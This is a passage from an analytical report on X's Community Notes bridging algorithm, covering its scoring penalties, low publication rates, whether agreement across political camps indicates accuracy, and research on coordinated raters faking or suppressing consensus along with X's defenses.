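The penalties hold the note's numbers down. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the intercept penalty currently has the same effect as adding 8.97 "ghost ratings" of zero helpfulness to every note. The factor penalty is a fifth as large, or about 1.79 ghost ratings.

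If five raters are at +0.5 and five at −0.5, the best value for $f_n$ is zero, and

$$i_n = \frac{10 \times 0.83}{10 + 8.97} \approx 0.44.$$

The note passes. If all ten raters are at +0.5, the algorithm has to minimize

$$10\,(0.83 - i_n - 0.5 f_n)^2 + 8.97\, i_n^2 + 1.79\, f_n^2.$$

The lowest point is at $i_n \approx 0.26$ and $f_n \approx 0.66$, so the note fails both tests, though it has just as many helpful ratings. More helpful ratings from the same camp, at +0.5, would not make it pass, because the intercept approaches 0.37 as their number grows and never reaches 0.40.

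The same method gives results for other mixtures of ratings:

| Raters at +0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | $i_n$ | $f_n$ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 helpful | 5 helpful | 0.44 | 0 | Yes |
| 7 helpful | 3 helpful | 0.42 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 8 helpful | 2 helpful | 0.39 | 0.31 | No |
| 10 helpful | none | 0.26 | 0.66 | No |
| 5 helpful | 5 not helpful | 0.17 | 0.58 | No |
| 21 helpful | 4 not helpful | 0.29 | 0.82 | No |

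The last row is the note that passed the old 84% rule. The second row shows that the camps don't have to contribute equally. In the real system, each new rating also slightly changes the estimates for the raters, so the exact cut-offs vary.

### Why most notes never appear

The ghost ratings make the threshold a test of volume as well as quality. If a note has $k$ ratings, and $\bar{r}$ is the average amount by which they exceed what generosity and viewpoint predict, then

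$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}.$$

With eight ratings from an evenly divided group like the one in the example, even unanimous approval gives only 0.39, which is too low. With ten, nine must be "helpful" and the tenth at least "somewhat helpful". With 50, 33 "helpful" ratings are enough even if the rest are "not helpful", and with 100, 61 are enough.

The fraction $k/(k + 8.97)$ discounts scores for noise, as the formula for rated articles did, which is a sensible precaution against lucky scores. The discount shrinks as ratings accumulate.

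Laprevotte points out that it also has an odd side effect, which is that a favorable rating can hurt a note. Suppose a generous rater ($i_u = 0.3$) shares a note's viewpoint closely enough that $f_u f_n = 0.15$. The model predicts a rating of 0.62 from her before accounting for the note's own merits, so her "helpful" leaves only 0.38 to attribute to those merits. A note exactly at the 0.40 threshold would fall below it because she approved.

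Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, examined all 1.6 million notes that contributors wrote between January 2021 and January 2025. Only 8.3% reached Helpful status, while 87.7% remained at "needs more ratings". Many posts attract several competing notes, but only 13.55% of posts with notes had one that reached Helpful status. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted the most notes, 90, and none had reached Helpful status when the researchers wrote. The rate has since risen a little. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or about 11%.

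In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, notes that succeeded took an average of 26 hours to appear. An earlier study they cite, by Thomas Renault and colleagues, found an average of 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. With either delay, most people who see a misleading post see it without the note.

The developers defend a low publication rate. Baxter, an engineer on the project, thinks it is probably good that many proposed notes never appear, because not all of them are accurate and well written. Coleman, who leads it, argues that even a correct note may do little good if half its readers consider it unfair, and that showing it could reduce trust in the whole system. Both arguments apply to notes that raters have considered and disagreed about, but not to notes that few people have rated.

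Laprevotte reconstructed the main scoring model and found 529,847 notes that met all of its conditions except the intercept threshold. About a third of these had ratings good enough to pass if more of the same kind had arrived, but usually they did not. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings that counted after their first day, and 69% received none after the third. For these notes, the score depended on how much attention they had attracted as well as how helpful people found them.

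Criticism of the delays led X to announce a pilot of a new way of scoring notes in November 2025, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025). Laprevotte describes a second scoring model, in use since late 2025, that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. The thresholds of 0.40 and 0.5 therefore no longer account for every published note.

He also proposes a different rule, which would publish a note if its ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes that X had already published. The comparison covers eight measures, including support, opposition and number of raters on each side. When he replayed the 2025–26 data, this rule added 35,945 notes. To check their quality, he used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. Of the ratings on the added notes, 85.8% were favorable, compared with 86.5% for the notes that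 X published but his rule did not. Lowering the intercept threshold to 0.31 instead added a similar number of notes, but only 83.8% of the ratings on them were favorable.

So the present threshold holds back many notes that ordinary users would find helpful, but releasing them would weaken protection against coordinated raters. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts could push through 17.7% of the pending notes they targeted if X added his rule to its own, compared with 4.0% under the main model alone.

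### Polis and agreement between groups

Polis, an online tool for public consultations, computes agreement in another way. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software uses the pattern of votes to sort people into opinion groups, then looks for statements with high "group-informed consensus", meaning agreement in every group. It gets this score by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

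$$C(s) = \prod_{g} p_g(s),$$

where $p_g(s)$ is the estimated share of group $g$ that agrees with statement $s$. Suppose a consultation has one group of 900 people and another of 100:

| | Agreement in the group of 900 | Agreement in the group of 100 | Agreement overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

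Polis ranks Statement B first, even though Statement A would win a simple vote. Multiplying the two groups' support rates gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, and a statement that almost nobody in one group supports scores close to zero.

Community Notes places each person on a continuous scale instead of sorting people into groups. Wojcik and colleagues considered this an advantage because their algorithm does not have to decide where one camp ends and the next begins. Under Polis, someone halfway between two groups counts fully as a member of one of them, and moving the boundary can change which statements win. But Polis can find more than two groups, whereas a single scale has only two ends. The Oversight Board thinks this matters in countries where politics, ethnicity, religion and language divide people in different ways. A misleading note about a minority could satisfy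 majority raters at both ends of the scale, and the minority's objections would barely affect the note's score.

Both methods favor whatever most people can accept, which can be a poor guide to what people think. Hafid and colleagues warn that selecting only for consensus may erase minority views and hide real conflicts. They studied data from Remesh, another consultation platform that uses bridging, which selects a few opinions to represent everyone's. One alternative is a rule from voting theory. Suppose a consultation with 100 participants selects five opinions. Whenever 20 people all approve of the same opinion, at least one of them must approve of something on the final list. In tests by Hafid and colleagues, no method did best by every democratic standard. This concern about consensus applies more to Polis and Remesh than to Community Notes, because a note on a misleading post does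 not have to represent the range of opinion.

### Which platforms use bridging, and what they disclose

Meta is the largest company to have followed X. In January 2025, it announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's open-source algorithm as a base. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar procedure, with some differences. Raters choose only between "helpful" and "not helpful", and their ratings start to count once they have submitted ten. The author of a post can ask for a further review of a note by different contributors. In September 2026, Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where it will not publish notes or move away from fact-checkers until it is confident that the system works. Laprevotte writes that YouTube and TikTok have piloted similar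 features.

X releases much more information than Meta. It publishes its code and data so that anyone can audit the results. The data include the notes, the individual ratings, and records of who enrolled as a contributor and when, which let Laprevotte and Mohammadi and colleagues study the system without X's help.

Meta has explained its rule in general terms but has not disclosed the threshold. It told the Oversight Board that the algorithm was too complex for it to state how many helpful ratings a note needs or how much the raters must usually disagree. It gave the Board some performance figures in confidence and said it planned to release data comparable to X's. Those data were not yet available when the Board issued its opinion in March 2026. In September, Meta still said on its page that it was working out how best to share such information.

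Meta's public figures are hard to interpret. By September 2026, it had 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes, and more than 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 notes per contributor and argues that little can be learned about effectiveness from the totals. Laprevotte, citing the Oversight Board, reports that Meta publishes 6% of proposed notes. Nobody outside the company can check how long those notes took to appear, or what kind of disagreement Meta's algorithm has learned to bridge. When the Board advised Meta on where to expand, it had to rely mostly on research about X.

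## Whether agreement across political camps is evidence of truth

A bridging algorithm works only from ratings and never compares a note with the facts. If its published notes are accurate, that must be because of how people rate them. The argument for expecting accuracy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People in opposed political camps make different mistakes.
2. Raters tend to approve accurate notes and reject inaccurate ones.
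3. So a note that both camps approve is probably accurate.

Even if the argument is sound, it covers only notes that win agreement, and a note that fails to win agreement may still be true. A bridging system can therefore fail by publishing false notes or by failing to publish true ones, and most of the evidence against Community Notes concerns the second failure.

### Why it matters which mistakes people share

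The best-known argument for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that everyone in a group has the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their answers are independent, meaning that learning one person is right doesn't change the chance that the others are. Then the larger the group, the more likely its majority vote is to be right, with the probability approaching certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 people and about 98% of the time with 101.

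Independence rarely holds, even among people who vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake for the same reason, such as having heard the same lying witness. We could try to restore independence by considering only cases with the same evidence, but in some of those cases the evidence misleads most people, and larger groups then do worse. If each person is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call the independence premise "notoriously violated", proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

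Bridging does not strictly need independence. It works even better if the camps' mistakes are opposed, so that each camp rejects the falsehoods that tempt the other. Suppose contributors propose 500 accurate notes and 500 inaccurate ones, and each camp approves 60% of the accurate notes and 20% of the inaccurate ones. A note that one particular camp approves then has a 75% chance of being accurate. Suppose also that both camps approve the same 180 accurate notes. The value of their agreement depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

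| The camps' mistakes | Accurate notes both approve | Inaccurate notes both approve | Share of jointly approved notes that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 180 | 0 | 100% |
| Independent | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Identical | 180 | 100 | 64% |

If the camps make identical mistakes, agreement between them is worse evidence than one camp's approval, because they share all of their mistakes but only some of their correct judgments. In all three cases, 320 of the 500 accurate notes go unpublished.

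### Party and other sources of error

The first premise holds up well for party politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, refitted X's model to 133 million ratings and compared the viewpoint factors with political positions inferred from which members of parliament people follow. The algorithm's axis lined up with the main political divide in all 13 countries studied. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the axis, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. Raters mostly approve notes that correct their opponents, so party loyalty alone is unlikely to explain why both camps approve a note.

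But many mistakes have nothing to do with party. Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the algorithm, acknowledged that a poorly sourced note may appeal to people by drawing on their assumptions. A note with the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon could please raters in both parties. Breaking news is another source of shared error, because everyone depends on the same early reports.

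There may also be a second political divide that X's single axis cannot represent. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note two coordinates instead of one. In a separate test on newer data, the second coordinate reduced the typical error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, and a third reduced it by only another 0.3%.

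Andreou and Sirivianos read the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second. To check that a second coordinate reflects people's outlook rather than the topic of a note, they estimated raters' positions without using any ratings of COVID-19 or Ukraine notes. They then used those positions to predict ratings on those two topics, and the second coordinate helped more than the first. The label "trust in institutions" is less certain, because they had no direct measure of trust and could not show that the coordinate in this test was the same as the second axis in their main analysis. Part of that axis may reflect region or language.

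If their reading is right, a Democrat and a Republican who both distrust health agencies may believe the same false claim about a vaccine, and X's algorithm would count their agreement as bridging. However, the data show notes going unpublished, not false notes being published. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, and sorted them into five groups by position on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group closest to the middle and 11.7% of those in the group furthest from it.

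Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful on their merits. Adding an axis would not be enough to publish the rest, because the two-axis model also gives these notes low intercepts and they would still fail under the present rule. X would have to decide whether to require agreement on both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or on either one, which would be looser.

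### Whether raters reward accuracy

Laboratory studies support the second premise. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which accuracy ratings from small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people predicted what most professional fact-checkers would conclude. There, researchers chose the headlines and balanced the groups, whereas Community Notes contributors choose which notes to rate and rate them for helpfulness, which involves more than accuracy.

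Sources seem to matter to raters. Andreou and Sirivianos cite *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025), which found that the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher if a note linked to an outside source. Raters gave lower ratings to notes that cited highly biased sources, whichever side the bias favored. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examined 664,000 notes in English. At least 5% of all the notes linked to a professional fact-check, compared with 7% of those with Helpful status and 1% of those rated not helpful.

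Borenstein and colleagues conclude that good notes cannot be produced without professional fact-checkers. That is too strong, because 93% of the successful notes did not link to fact-checkers, though some may have relied on them indirectly. Their argument is stronger for conspiracy theories and other broad narratives, which are hard to rebut in a short note. Notes on those subjects were much more likely to cite a fact-check.

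This reliance complicates the argument from agreement. If both camps approve a note because they accept the same fact-check, the reliability of their agreement depends partly on the fact-checker's accuracy, and an error in the fact-check would mislead both. But Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favored one side. A source's claim gets stronger support when people who distrust the source accept it than when people who already trust the source do.

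Wojcik and colleagues worried that readers might dismiss a well-sourced note because it sounded combative or was hard to read. People in both camps tend to dislike a hectoring tone, so a polite but weak note may do better than a blunt, correct one.

### The accuracy of published notes

Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues directly tested the accuracy of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in a 2024 study published in the medical journal *JAMA*. Evaluators working with an infectious disease specialist graded a random sample of notes from the program's first year worldwide. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% of the notes were entirely accurate, 2% were partly accurate and 0.5% were inaccurate. Almost half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research, and only 7% cited low-credibility sources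 such as blogs and tabloids.

According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the sample contained 205 notes, and the evaluators agreed on accuracy in 96% of cases before discussing their differences. About 200 notes were accurate, four were partly accurate and one was inaccurate. With a sample this small, the true rate of inaccurate notes could be close to 3%, which would still be low.

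This is the best evidence for the argument from agreement, but it covers only one subject, and many of the claims were easy to check. Conspiracy theories were the target of 37% of the notes. In *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, Allen and Ayers attribute the high accuracy partly to the notes' focus on clear factual errors, such as the claim that vaccines contain mind-control chips. A note correcting such a claim will usually be right whether or not people from different political camps approve it.

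Researchers would also have to grade notes that lacked cross-camp agreement to find out how much agreement itself indicates accuracy. If 95% of those rejected notes were accurate too, agreement would be very weak evidence of accuracy. Grading rejected notes on other subjects would also show how many accurate notes the system leaves out.

### True notes that nobody sees

Only about a tenth of proposed notes reach Helpful status. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes about elections did worse than other notes in all four of the elections they examined:

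| Election | Election notes that reached Helpful status | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation succeeded. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar pattern with different keywords and later data. X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza.

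Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the algorithm typically cannot settle the most polarizing content, whether or not it is factual. This is because the scoring formula gives a low intercept to a note that one camp approves and the other rejects, even if the note is true. But their figures don't show how many of the unpublished election notes were true. Election notes may contain opinions or poor arguments more often than other notes do, and raters are right to reject those.

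In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late batch. The facts were clear. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to the Associated Press's automated results feed. The feed updated the totals for one group of candidates, including the incumbent Karen Bass, about 60 seconds before it updated the group that included Pratt, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass's 12,850. County records and the Trump administration's chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles both confirmed that the claim was false.

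DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, and eight argued that it was true. X had published none of the 60 when she downloaded the data on June 10. X's AI tool for drafting notes made a mistake that people could easily have made too. It confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had shown and drafted a note supporting the claim, though it later corrected the note.

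The system therefore avoided publishing a falsehood but withheld 51 true corrections. An independent dashboard classified nearly all of these notes as having plenty of ratings but no consensus, so a shortage of ratings does not explain the result. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check. She inferred this from the notes and their status, not from individual ratings, but it fits the way the algorithm works. Ordinary disagreement would be enough to block the notes, without any deliberate campaign.

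This is only one case, and DiResta chose it because the system had failed. But 85% of the notes that didn't win agreement across camps were accurate, so a lack of agreement can be very poor evidence that a note is false.

Some notes go unpublished simply because too few people rate them. X had published 7.76% of notes written in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, while the typical note worldwide had 37. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%. In this case, recruiting more raters would help more than changing the rule.

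### Meta's record in 2026

On Meta's platforms, notes rarely appear on the claims that professional fact-checkers choose to examine. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had a note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

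Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its US fact-checking program, and that its system is newer than X's. Both sets of figures could be right, because Meta's contributors may be correcting different posts. Without seeing Meta's ratings, outsiders cannot tell whether notes on the debunked posts failed for lack of agreement or were never written.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote in the United States since Meta dropped its fact-checkers there. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the vote and used an AI model to sort them by topic. About a quarter, 1,669, concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. But many of the notes offered opinions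 or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

Such notes are a problem for the second premise, though they are not necessarily false. If raters from both camps call an opinion helpful, their agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy. Mantzarlis studied only notes that Meta had published, so his data cannot show how many true corrections about the election were never published.

### Why the designers require consensus

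The designers of Community Notes never relied only on the argument that agreement is evidence of truth. Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes that improve readers' understanded of the claims in a post and that people with a wide range of views find helpful. The second goal was about legitimacy, because the designers wanted corrections that readers would not dismiss as the work of the other side. This is why Coleman defends withholding even a correct note if many readers would consider it unfair.

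The effect of notes on sharing supports part of this reply. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) compared posts that received a published note with similar posts that did not. A published note reduced reposts by 61.2% over roughly the next 12 hours. The reduction was almost the same among left-leaning users (62.5%) and right-leaning users (62.6%), but smaller for posts about politics and health than for other posts. Users were also more likely to delete their posts if a note had scored just above the threshold for publication than just below it.

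Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated what would have happened to posts with published notes if the notes had not appeared. They compared each post with an average of posts without notes, built to closely match the post's history before its note. They found that notes reduced later reposts by 46.1%.

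Because notes usually arrive late, the effect on a post's total reposts is much smaller. Slaughter and colleagues estimate it at 11.6%, and Chuai and colleagues at 14.9%.

These results show that notes influence people in both camps, but not that the notes are true, since a convincing false note might also reduce sharing. They also don't show what would happen if X published notes that one camp had rejected, because every published note in these studies had already won agreement across camps. *Trust the crowd* (2026) found that crowdsourced fact-checks were as effective as expert ones at reducing confidence in misinformation. This supports the use of Community Notes but weakens the claim that a correction needs the crowd's approval to work.

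The designers' reply is a good reason for caution about which notes to display. But it also means that a missing note is weak evidence of whether a post is true, and readers may not realize this. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If notes have the same effect, a system that regularly corrects scams but rarely corrects election rumors could make the rumors more believable.

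Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X chooses how much polarizing content goes unresolved, because it sets the threshold and the penalties in the algorithm. They and DiResta think notes should complement professional fact-checking rather than replace it. A fact-checker could have checked the Los Angeles claim against the county's count and labeled it false, regardless of which camp objected. DiResta accepts, though, that many readers would have dismissed the label as biased.

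## How agreement across camps is faked or blocked, and what defends against it

Ordinary partisan disagreement was enough to keep the Los Angeles corrections hidden. A group that coordinates its ratings can also make a poor note look as if both camps support it, or vote down a good note until the algorithm no longer finds agreement. Blocking agreement takes very little preparation, but faking it takes more because the group's accounts must appear to disagree with one another about other notes.

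### Feigned viewpoints

Community Notes infers viewpoints from past ratings, so an account that rates notes the way conservatives do counts as conservative, whoever runs it. One person could give several accounts different rating histories, and the algorithm would treat their later agreement as support from both camps. This is synthetic consensus, the appearance of agreement across camps produced by coordinated accounts. It is a case of adversarial Goodhart, because past ratings reliably indicate viewpoint only while nobody has a reason to fake them.

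Bridging still makes cheating harder than the old 84% rule did. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much protection bridging gives. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so the developers were largely testing their own system. The team ran all its tests in simulation, using X's public data up to January 2025, with 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings.

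The researchers first checked whether accounts could acquire a chosen viewpoint. Each of 100 simulated accounts rated 100 existing notes, and the accounts ended up between about −0.4 and +0.4 on the political axis. They then took notes less than two weeks old, whose status had not yet locked, and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each one over the threshold of 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

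| Notes with an intercept below | Raters between −0.4 and +0.4 | Raters between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that attackers could occupy any position found among real raters. Within the range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure is 7.0%. Most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to the threshold, and no note that raters had clearly rejected could pass with so few ratings. A note can also score low and still be correct, as the 51 notes from Los Angeles show. The percentages therefore measure how many verdicts a small group could change, not how many falsehoods it could publish.

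Selvam and colleagues estimate that lifting one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers, because X requires every rater to verify one. The estimate covers one month of phone service and ten ratings. It leaves out the ratings that build each account's history, which would add about $50 at the same price per rating, although an attacker could reuse the accounts.

X's full system is harder to manipulate than these figures suggest. The study covers only the core formula and assumes that nobody else reacts, but a note that reaches Helpful status attracts many more raters, who may reverse that status. On the other hand, the researchers chose the extra ratings one at a time with an approximate method, and a more thorough search might have shown that fewer were enough.

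### Ratings that have the opposite effect

The same analysis showed that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The algorithm in effect plots a note's ratings on a graph, with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis, and fits a straight line through the points. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint factor, and its height at the political center is the note intercept. If all the raters have nearly the same viewpoint, their ratings barely constrain the slope, so one "not helpful" rating from further out can tilt the line enough to raise its height at the center.

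Suppose that 50 raters at +0.5 all find a note helpful, and that one more person, at +1, then rates it. With the same assumptions as in the worked example of the base algorithm, the results are:

| Rating from the person at +1 | $i_n$ | $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Helpful | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Not helpful | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The critical rating pulls down the far end of the line, which tilts the rest upward and raises the note's score. X would still not publish this note, because its viewpoint factor is above 0.5 and nobody from the other camp has supported it. The increase makes some sense, since an objection from the far end of the note's own camp suggests that its support is not purely partisan. But the person who objected wanted to lower the score. Laprevotte had found the reverse problem, in which a favorable rating can lower a note's score.

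A scoring rule is monotonic if more support never hurts an item and more opposition never helps it. The core formula of Community Notes is not monotonic, because a "helpful" rating can lower a note's score and a "not helpful" rating can raise it. Selvam and colleagues expect the "not helpful" case to be rare, but they consider it undesirable.

### Blocking a note

A group that wants to keep a note hidden doesn't have to feign anything. Its members can all belong to one camp, because they only have to withhold that camp's support. Laprevotte simulated both kinds of attack on 10,000 notes each, using established accounts and his reconstruction of X's main scoring model:

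| Coordinated accounts | Pending notes they could get published | Published notes they could get hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| Up to 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| Up to 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| Up to 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Suppression is so much easier partly because most published notes barely pass. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, their median intercept was 0.416, just above the 0.40 threshold. X has some protection against suppression that the simulation leaves out. For example, some published notes keep their status until their intercept falls below 0.39, though that is a small margin.

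*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated data to test how bad raters could affect the whole system, because nobody knows how helpful each real note truly is. The researchers created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.8 million ratings distributed as they are on X. They gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true generosity and viewpoint. The simulated raters followed the equation that the algorithm assumes, with some randomness. The researchers then ran X's open-source code on the ratings and compared its verdicts with the notes' true helpfulness.

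The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that go unpublished, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, suppression was 1.3% and pollution was 7%. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, both rates were around 30–40%, even though every rater was honest and neither raters nor notes were polarized. Suppression exceeded 80% when raters varied widely in generosity, and pollution came close to 80% when the notes were highly polarized.

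Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who voted as usual on unhelpful notes but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordination, both error rates reached 100%. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its verdicts, and this worked well while bad raters were few. Above 12%, the bad raters changed the verdicts, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

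Coordinated bad raters who targeted only one side's helpful notes suppressed all of them when they made up about 20% of the population, while the other side's notes were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of the population. The share needed was lowest when raters were polarized and chose notes by political side.

These shares refer to all raters in the system. On X, 5% would be about 75,000 people, far more than any known campaign has involved. Unlike real partisans, the simulated bad raters also knew which notes were truly helpful, so in this respect the study exaggerates the danger of a system-wide breakdown. But it spread their effort over thousands of notes, and by Laprevotte's figures, a handful of accounts can be enough when they concentrate on one note.

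### The influence of the most active raters

Real ratings already come from relatively few people. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 184 million ratings that about 1.3 million raters submitted between January 2021 and December 2025. A fifth of the raters produced about four fifths of the ratings. In a sample of notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning, the most active tenth of raters were also more polarized than the rest and tended to defend Republican posts.

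To test how much these people matter, the researchers removed the most active raters from the data and reran X's algorithm. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their "helpful" status, and another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. When they removed 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total, the overlap between the old and new sets of "not helpful" notes fell to 69%.

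The experiment shows that thousands of verdicts depend on ten accounts. Anyone who controlled such accounts, or drove their owners away, could change many outcomes without persuading either camp. This is not evidence that the ten cheated, and some of them may be the program's most conscientious volunteers. Removing them also leaves notes with fewer ratings, which in itself lowers intercepts, so a note could lose its status even if none of the ten had slanted their ratings. The live system is also more stable than the one tested, because it has a two-week lock on verdicts that the researchers had to disable.

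### The network that favored the UK Conservatives

Only one case of political manipulation of Community Notes seems to be documented. Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from Conservative Party posts, including some by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Best for Britain's *Top government politicians more likely to be caught sharing misleading content* suggests a possible motive. While the Conservatives were still in office, the campaign group counted 73 posts with notes from their accounts, compared with 15 from the official opposition.

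The five accounts rated 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they protected as unhelpful. They also wrote notes saying that no correction was necessary, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. Notes on the 84 posts the group targeted lost their Helpful status more often than usual, though not always.

Nobody has established who ran the accounts or whether they had any connection with the party. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not answer Indicator's questions before publication. The number of notes that would have survived without the network is also uncertain, since other people rated them too and published notes sometimes lose their status anyway. Some of the notes may have deserved to lose that status, because Indicator found that the group's arguments were not always wrong.

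The case fits the simulations in that the group chose suppression, the easier attack, and five accounts seem to have been enough to have an effect. The group did little to disguise itself, so a more careful one could have escaped notice.

### Defenses on X

Many defenses against synthetic consensus add a condition that a note must meet before publication. These conditions don't help against suppression and can make it easier, because each one adds another way for a note to fail.

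This is true of the newest one, which Selvam and colleagues developed and X has adopted. X asks a sample of contributors to rate particular notes and calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note cannot reach Helpful status. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, as they can with ordinary ratings. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to control the sample, raising the cost of attacking one note from about $30 to about $3,000.

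That estimate comes from the researchers' cost model, not from a trial of the live filter. The filter also needs enough solicited ratings. In one group of 11,498 unpublished notes that Laprevotte examined, only 635 had enough for him to grade. Requesting more ratings would fix this, but contributors have limited time. Selvam and colleagues also describe the filter only as a way to block notes, so a high score from the sample does not rescue a good note that a coordinated group has pushed below the threshold.

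X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change. This check best fits the way synthetic consensus works, because accounts that support one target after another leave a visible pattern. It can also work against suppression. But a single attack with new accounts leaves little pattern to find. The check could also wrongly flag like-minded volunteers as conspirators, since people who follow the same politicians often rate the same notes the same way.

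Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the political axis. It stops a large one-sided crowd from publishing a note. But it adds almost no protection against attackers who feign viewpoints, because they already have accounts on both sides. The minimum may also be hard to meet for notes with few raters, such as those in Greek, even if nobody objects to them.

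X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, to limit their influence. If the score drops too far, the note needs more ratings. This catches attackers who use the same accounts many times, but it also delays notes that depend on honest people who rate a lot.

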